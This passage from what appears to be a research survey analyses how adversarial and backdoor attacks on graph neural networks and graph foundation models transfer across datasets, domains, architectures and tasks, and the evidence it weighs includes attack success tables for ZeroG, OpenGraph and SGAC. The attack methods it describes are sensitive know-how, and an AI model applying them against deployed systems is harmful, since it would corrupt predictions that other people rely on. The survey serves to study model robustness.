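Suppose an attack's success rate is 0.60 in the baseline, 0.40 when only the domain changes, 0.45 when only the model changes and 0.10 when both change. Changing the domain alone lowers the rate by 0.20, and changing the model alone lowers it by 0.15. If these losses added up, the rate with both changes would be 0.25, so the combination lowers it by another 0.15. A study that reports only the 0.60 and the 0.10 shows a total loss of 0.50, but not how much of it is due to the domain and how much to the model.

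Each cell needs its own random control, because random changes do more harm on some graphs than on others. It also needs an attack designed directly on the target graph and model. If that attack fails too, the target is robust to this kind of change, and a low transfer rate is weak evidence about the distance between the domains.

Research on images shows how easily the effects of changing the domain and changing the model get mixed. *NAT* (2025) trains a generator that alters pictures and tests it on classifiers trained on other data, including datasets of birds and aircraft. With one attempt per image, the classifiers' average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 40.9%, while earlier generators left it between 44% and 71%. The classifiers had three different architectures, so at least two of them differed from the model the generator learned from. The average is fair for ranking generators, but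 it doesn't show whether a new dataset or a new architecture hinders transfer more.

### What counts as a different domain?

Cora and Citeseer are both citation networks of computer-science papers, so moving from one to the other is better called cross-dataset transfer. Transfer is cross-domain in the strict sense only when it moves to a different field, such as a social network, where links may record friendships or replies and classes may describe kinds of user.

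Many papers use "domain" more loosely, for anything from a different time period to a different task. Kumar and Mishra call PubMed a "far" domain from Cora, although both are citation networks. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between shopping periods on one e-commerce site, between time slices of one citation network and between countries in another. The review of image attacks by Wang and colleagues counts attacks on other tasks, such as object detection, as transfer across domains.

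A graph that is new to the attacker can also be part of the model's pretraining data. AnyGraph, one of the foundation models that Kumar and Mishra attacked, was pretrained on Cora but not on Citeseer. Edge attacks designed directly on each graph had a success rate of 0.40 on Cora and 0.26 on Citeseer, so pretraining on Cora gave no visible protection.

### What can an attacker carry to another graph?

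A list of edge flips can't be reused on another graph, because it identifies nodes by arbitrary numbers. Renumbering Cora's papers would make an instruction such as "delete the link between papers 12 and 840" wrong, even though the graph would be unchanged. In Citeseer, the same numbers belong to unrelated papers, so applying the list there would amount to random changes. Images have less of this problem, because two pictures of the same size have pixels in the same positions.

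An attacker who wants to reuse work on a new graph has to carry something that doesn't refer to particular nodes:

| What moves | What the new graph must share |
|---|---|
| A feature or embedding vector | Coordinates with the same meaning |
| Edited class descriptions | Classes with the same or similar descriptions |
| A node generator | A feature or text format that the generator can produce |
| A learned attack policy | Inputs that the policy can read |

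Raw word features don't meet the first condition because each dataset has its own word list, so the twelfth column stands for one word in Cora and another in Citeseer. Embedding vectors can meet it if the same text encoder produces them for both graphs.

Models such as ZeroG and One-for-All (OFA) compare each node's text with descriptions of the classes, so changing one description can affect every node in the graph. Kumar and Mishra allowed up to eight word changes per class and required the new text to stay similar to the old. Their attack removed 32% of ZeroG's clean accuracy on Cora, 69% on Citeseer and 57% on PubMed, but had no effect on the Reddit and Instagram networks. They designed the edits separately for each graph, so the results don't show whether an edited description would work in another graph with a similar class.

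*Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on the foundation model GraphCLIP that uses something close to a node generator. A backdoor attack trains a hidden response to a trigger into a model. Here, a language model rewrites the target's text, and a learned selector chooses up to three nodes from a pool of genuine texts and attaches them to the target. The selector compares embeddings, so it could in principle run on any graph whose text the same encoder can process. The paper evaluates the attack across datasets and, separately, on other victim models. If the attacker rebuilds the trigger for each model, good results on several models show that the method is widely applicable, not that one trigger transfers between them.

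The same distinction applies to attacks repeated in several domains. Kumar and Mishra altered node features to attack GraphAny, another foundation model, and removed 87% to 98% of its accuracy on the citation networks and at least 61% on two networks of Amazon products. These results show that GraphAny is vulnerable in several domains, but they don't measure transfer between domains, because the attack computed new changes for each graph.

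A learned attack policy can work on new graphs because it is a rule for choosing changes to a graph. RL-S2V, for example, attacked new synthetic graphs without further queries. But the same random process generated those graphs and its training graphs, so the domain hadn't changed.

### How foundation models hold the model fixed

The weight matrices of a GCN trained on Cora are sized for that graph's word list and seven classes. Citeseer has a different word list and six classes, so neither matrix fits. Moving to Citeseer therefore requires training a new GCN, which changes the weights along with the graph. In the "same model, different domain" cell, at most the architecture stays the same.

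A foundation model avoids this by converting every graph into a common representation before making predictions. Kumar and Mishra write such a model as g(Φ(x)), where Φ converts a graph x into the common representation and the decoder g makes predictions from it. The six models they attacked do this conversion in different ways. ZeroG and OFA use text embeddings. OpenGraph and AnyGraph compute each node's vector from the main patterns in the adjacency matrix, so that every graph yields vectors of the same length. GFT assigns each node to the nearest entries in a fixed codebook, and GraphAny combines the outputs of simple linear models that it solves separately for each graph.

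They argue that a shared representation creates a shared weakness, because a harmful shift in it can affect every domain. Their own control experiment limits this claim. Ordinary GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models lost more than half of their correct predictions once changes to the vectors just before the final step reached 48% to 70% of the vectors' length. GraphAny and AnyGraph reached that point at 62% and 56%, so their shared representations were about as fragile as an ordinary network's. Only OpenGraph was much more fragile, at 12%.

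Even OpenGraph's weakness is hard to exploit from outside. Changing its node vectors directly lowered its accuracy on Cora from 75% to 1%, but a real attacker can change only the edges, and a conversion step weakened those changes. The shared representation lets researchers test cross-domain transfer but doesn't guarantee that an attacker can achieve it.

### One vector, several graphs

Kumar and Mishra's clearest test keeps the model fixed. They computed a single vector on Cora to cause as many errors as possible when added to node embeddings, then applied it unchanged to Citeseer and PubMed. They did this with a vector that could point in any direction and with one that had to stay within the 16 main directions of the shared representation. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each vector removed.

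| Length of the vector | Directions allowed | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | All | 0.563 | 0.344 | 0.022 |
| 1.34 | 16 shared | 0.335 | 0.341 | 0.080 |
| 2.68 | All | 0.762 | 0.344 | 0.060 |
| 2.68 | 16 shared | 0.511 | 0.344 | 0.222 |

The unrestricted vector was stronger on Cora but did no more damage on PubMed than a random vector of the same length. The restricted vector was a third weaker on Cora but removed 22% of the accuracy on PubMed. Its success on PubMed was 43% of its success on Cora, compared with 8% for the unrestricted vector. The result varied little over three seeds.

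Kumar and Mishra explain that about half of the unrestricted vector's budget went into directions that matter only on Cora. The results are roughly consistent with this, since a restricted vector of half the length (1.34 instead of 2.68) scored 0.080 on PubMed, not far from the unrestricted vector's 0.060. In their explanation, the unrestricted vector exploits the peculiarities of one graph, much as an attack can exploit the peculiarities of one surrogate model.

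The Citeseer column is uninformative. The model's clean accuracy was only 27%, and every vector lowered it to about 18%, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six classes. The four results are almost identical, as they would be if each vector pushed nearly all the papers into the same class, and a stronger vector that did the same couldn't have lowered accuracy further.

The restriction may also require knowledge that the attacker lacks. Kumar and Mishra find the shared directions by matching representations of the same content in two domains. An attacker who has only Cora might find directions that are less useful. Like their score-based attack on ZeroG, this attack changes embeddings that a real user cannot submit.

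Since PubMed is also a citation network, the table measures transfer across datasets within one domain. A separate test measured transfer across domains by applying a shift designed on Cora to social networks. Against ZeroG, the shift scored 0.05 on the Reddit network, where a random shift scored 0.055, and 0.20 on Instagram. Kumar and Mishra count both as failures, but 0.20 is almost as high as the 0.222 they count as a success on PubMed. Instagram had no random control, so the 0.20 could mean weak transfer or none.

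The failure on Reddit also has two possible explanations. The domains may be too far apart, or a single shift may have little effect on ZeroG's predictions on Reddit wherever the attacker designs it. The class-description edits give some reason to suspect the second explanation. They had no effect on either social network even though the attacker designed them on those networks, and changing the class embeddings directly removed at most 2% of the accuracy. Testing a shift designed on Reddit itself would show which explanation is right.

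### The same move can succeed on one model and fail on another

In this separate test, a shift designed on Cora scored 0.43 on PubMed against OFA but only 0.01 against ZeroG. The graphs were the same in both cases, so the effect of changing the dataset depends on the model. This kind of interaction shows up in the two-by-two design but not in a single cross-domain figure.

Kumar and Mishra attribute the difference to normalisation. ZeroG standardises its node embeddings, which includes subtracting their average. If an attacker adds the same vector v to every embedding xᵢ, the average also rises by v, and

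(xᵢ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xᵢ − x̄

so the shift disappears. OFA has no such step. They suggest standardising each graph separately as a cheap defence against transfer.

The explanation is plausible for PubMed but doesn't fit ZeroG's score of 0.72 on Citeseer, because exact cancellation would have left every prediction unchanged. The attack may have shifted only some of the nodes, so that the average moved less than their embeddings did. An attacker could do this deliberately. In tests on GraphAny, standardisation cut the success of an attack that ignored it from 0.377 to 0.107, but an attack that accounted for it reached 0.391.

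The comparison between OFA and ZeroG is also less direct than it looks, because Kumar and Mishra replaced OFA's trained decoder with a simpler comparison of texts and ran ZeroG without two of its usual components. The contrast shows how much it can matter how the embeddings are read, but the full models might behave differently.

### The task is a third factor

Two models may differ in task as well as architecture. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2021) presents TANDIS, an attack that requires no knowledge of the victim's architecture or task. The attacker sees the graph but no labels, and makes no queries. The attack relies on the idea that any GNN will probably make mistakes about a node whose neighborhood has changed enough.

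It defines this change, called neighbourhood distortion, as

δ = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

where N and N′ are the sets of nodes within k steps of the target before and after the attack. For example, if the target had 10 nodes in reach and one new edge brings in another 10, the two sets share 10 of 20 nodes and the distortion is 0.5. Finding the edges that maximise it is NP-hard even for two steps, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. TANDIS therefore trains a reinforcement-learning policy to pick flips one by one, as RL-S2V does.

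The policy doesn't use the task or the victim, so researchers can vary both without changing the attack. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy on PubMed, in per cent, when TANDIS could change one edge per target. Link prediction predicts whether two nodes have a link, and pairwise classification predicts whether they belong to the same class.

| Victim | Node classification | Link prediction | Pairwise classification |
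|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 41.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 9.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| GAT | 20.9 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Changing the task mattered more here than changing the architecture. The GCN lost 41.6% of its accuracy in node classification but 3.5% in link prediction. It was also the most vulnerable model in node classification and the least vulnerable in pairwise classification. In link prediction, GAT was more vulnerable than the GCN, with a drop of 7.4%. But a researcher who compared a GCN that classifies nodes with a GAT that predicts links would see the drop shrink from 41.6% to 7.4% and might conclude that attacks transfer poorly to GAT.

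The number of flips can also change which model loses more accuracy. In node classification on Cora, the GCN lost 19.2% of its accuracy after one flip, while P-GNN, a model that uses nodes' positions in the graph, lost only 4.9%. After 20 flips, the GCN had lost 58.1% and P-GNN 81.1%.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that hiding the model and the task doesn't protect a GNN. Their results support this for the tasks they tested, although a single flip did little harm outside node classification. They trained a separate policy for each dataset, so they don't address cross-domain transfer. The trained policy can run on an unseen graph, so it would be well suited to a test of this.

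### Two foundation models on one graph

To test transfer between models, Kumar and Mishra kept the graph fixed and applied edge flips made for AnyGraph to OpenGraph, and vice versa. The same flips can be applied to both models because both receive the same nodes. The results below are for changes to 20% of the edges.

| Flips designed on | Victim | Graph | Drop on the surrogate | Drop on the victim | Random flips on the victim |
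|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyGraph | OpenGraph | Citeseer | 0.207 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| AnyGraph | OpenGraph | Cora | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| OpenGraph | AnyGraph | Citeseer | 0.159 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| OpenGraph | AnyGraph | Cora | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

On Citeseer, the attack lowered the victim's performance by 0.095 whether the victim was OpenGraph or AnyGraph, but it transferred better to AnyGraph. Random edge flips alone lowered OpenGraph's performance by 0.075, so choosing edges with the surrogate added only 0.020. Random flips hardly affected AnyGraph, so almost all of its drop depended on which edges the attacker chose.

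The figures are averages over only two seeds. When Kumar and Mishra attacked OpenGraph directly on Citeseer, the results had a standard deviation of 0.02, as large as the apparent gain from flips chosen using AnyGraph. With half as many flips on Cora, those chosen using AnyGraph did no more damage to OpenGraph than random ones (0.028 against 0.029). The evidence for transfer from OpenGraph to AnyGraph is stronger, but the effect is still small.

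The two models also perform different tasks. OpenGraph classifies nodes and is scored by accuracy. AnyGraph predicts links and is scored by Recall@20, the share of true links that appear among its top 20 suggestions. A drop of 0.095 therefore means something different in each direction, and the experiment changes the task along with the model. TANDIS's results suggest that changing the task could matter a great deal. The difference between the two random controls may also come from the tasks rather than the models.

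A plain GCN was a more effective surrogate for attacking OpenGraph. Kumar and Mishra used Metattack and PGD to design edge flips on a GCN, and compared them with their own attack, tailored to OpenGraph. The table again shows the drop in OpenGraph's accuracy with 20% of the edges changed.

| Graph | Tailored attack | Metattack from a GCN | PGD from a GCN | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.104 |
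| Cora | 0.037 | 0.231 | 0.247 | 0.086 |
| PubMed | 0.304 | – | 0.632 | 0.059 |

The tailored attack did less damage than the substitute-based attack on all three graphs, and less than random flips on Cora, probably mainly because it couldn't compute useful gradients. OpenGraph builds its node vectors from a decomposition of the adjacency matrix whose leading values are nearly equal. A tiny change to the graph can therefore rotate the result a long way, which makes the gradients unstable, so the attack treated that part of the calculation as fixed. A GCN has no such step. An attacker who knows the victim model but uses an unsuitable method can therefore do less damage than one who uses a good method on a substitute.

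On Cora and Citeseer, the flips that Metattack designed on a GCN did about 2.7 times as much damage to OpenGraph as the flips designed on AnyGraph. This doesn't show that a GCN is more similar to OpenGraph than AnyGraph is, because the attacks differed in both method and goal. The flips designed on AnyGraph were meant to disrupt link prediction, while Metattack and PGD were meant to cause the kind of error used to evaluate OpenGraph.

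### A study that varies both the data and the architecture

Kumar and Mishra test changes of graph and changes of model separately, so their main comparisons don't include a case where both change. Liu and colleagues come closer to testing that case with an attack called SGAC. Their domains are shopping periods, time slices and countries.

The setting is vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different information about the same nodes and train a joint model without sharing the raw data. Each organisation turns its own features and links into embeddings, and a server combines the embeddings into a prediction. The attacker is one of these organisations and alters its own embeddings so that the server predicts a class of the attacker's choice, regardless of what the others send.

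The attacker can't see the server's model or the training labels, but it has a labelled graph from another domain and the gradients the server sent back during training. SGAC trains a surrogate of the server on the labelled graph. A second network predicts which domain each embedding came from, and SGAC adjusts the embeddings until the domains are hard to distinguish, so that what the surrogate learns in one domain also applies in the other. SGAC also gives less weight to classes that seem to be missing from the victim's graph.

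In SGAC, the surrogate's training data comes from another domain, but the attacker computes the final change for its own embeddings in the victim's domain and uses it there. Unlike the experiment with the vector designed on Cora, the SGAC experiment therefore tests whether labels from another domain are enough for an attacker.

The table gives the share of test nodes that the server assigned to the attacker's class. In the first two columns, the attacker and the organisation that runs the server both used GCNs. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results for GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN, one over the four pairs in which both used the same architecture and the other over the 12 in which they didn't.

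| Dataset | Victim's own data, GCN | Other domain, GCN | Other domain, same architecture | Other domain, different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali-CVR (shopping) | 97.8% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| Arxiv (citations) | 91.7% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| MAG (citations) | 94.6% | 83.6% | 83.5% | 80.0% |

Using data from another domain lowered the success rate by 11 to 12 points, and mismatched architectures lowered it by another 3 to 4. The domain appears to matter more in this setting, but in the first column the attacker also has real test inputs from the other organisations, so part of the 11 to 12 points may reflect that advantage. The success rate also counts nodes that already belonged to the attacker's class, which would be about one in ten nodes if there were ten equally common classes.

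These results fill three of the four cells. The missing cell combines the victim's own data with different architectures. Without it, we can't tell whether an attack loses 3 to 4 points from an architecture mismatch regardless of the surrogate's data, or loses more when that data also comes from elsewhere. The architectures in the table also belong to two participants in the joint system, not to a surrogate and its victim. Liu and colleagues instead varied the depth of the surrogate and the server's model, and success on each dataset varied by at most five points. All of those models were MLPs, so the test covers only a mild mismatch.

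SGAC also provides some of the evidence missing from the studies of model extraction, because it reports both fidelity (how often the surrogate agrees with the server) and the attack's success rate. On the shopping data, a version without SGAC's three main components had a fidelity of 30% and a success rate of 41%. Adding the component that learns more general embeddings raised these to 47% and 54%, and adding the one that aligns the domains raised them to 79% and 72%. The third component, which creates varied imitations of the other organisations' inputs to train the attack on, raised the success rate to 86% but left fidelity at 79%. Success therefore rose along with fidelity, but a better search on an equally faithful surrogate raised it further.
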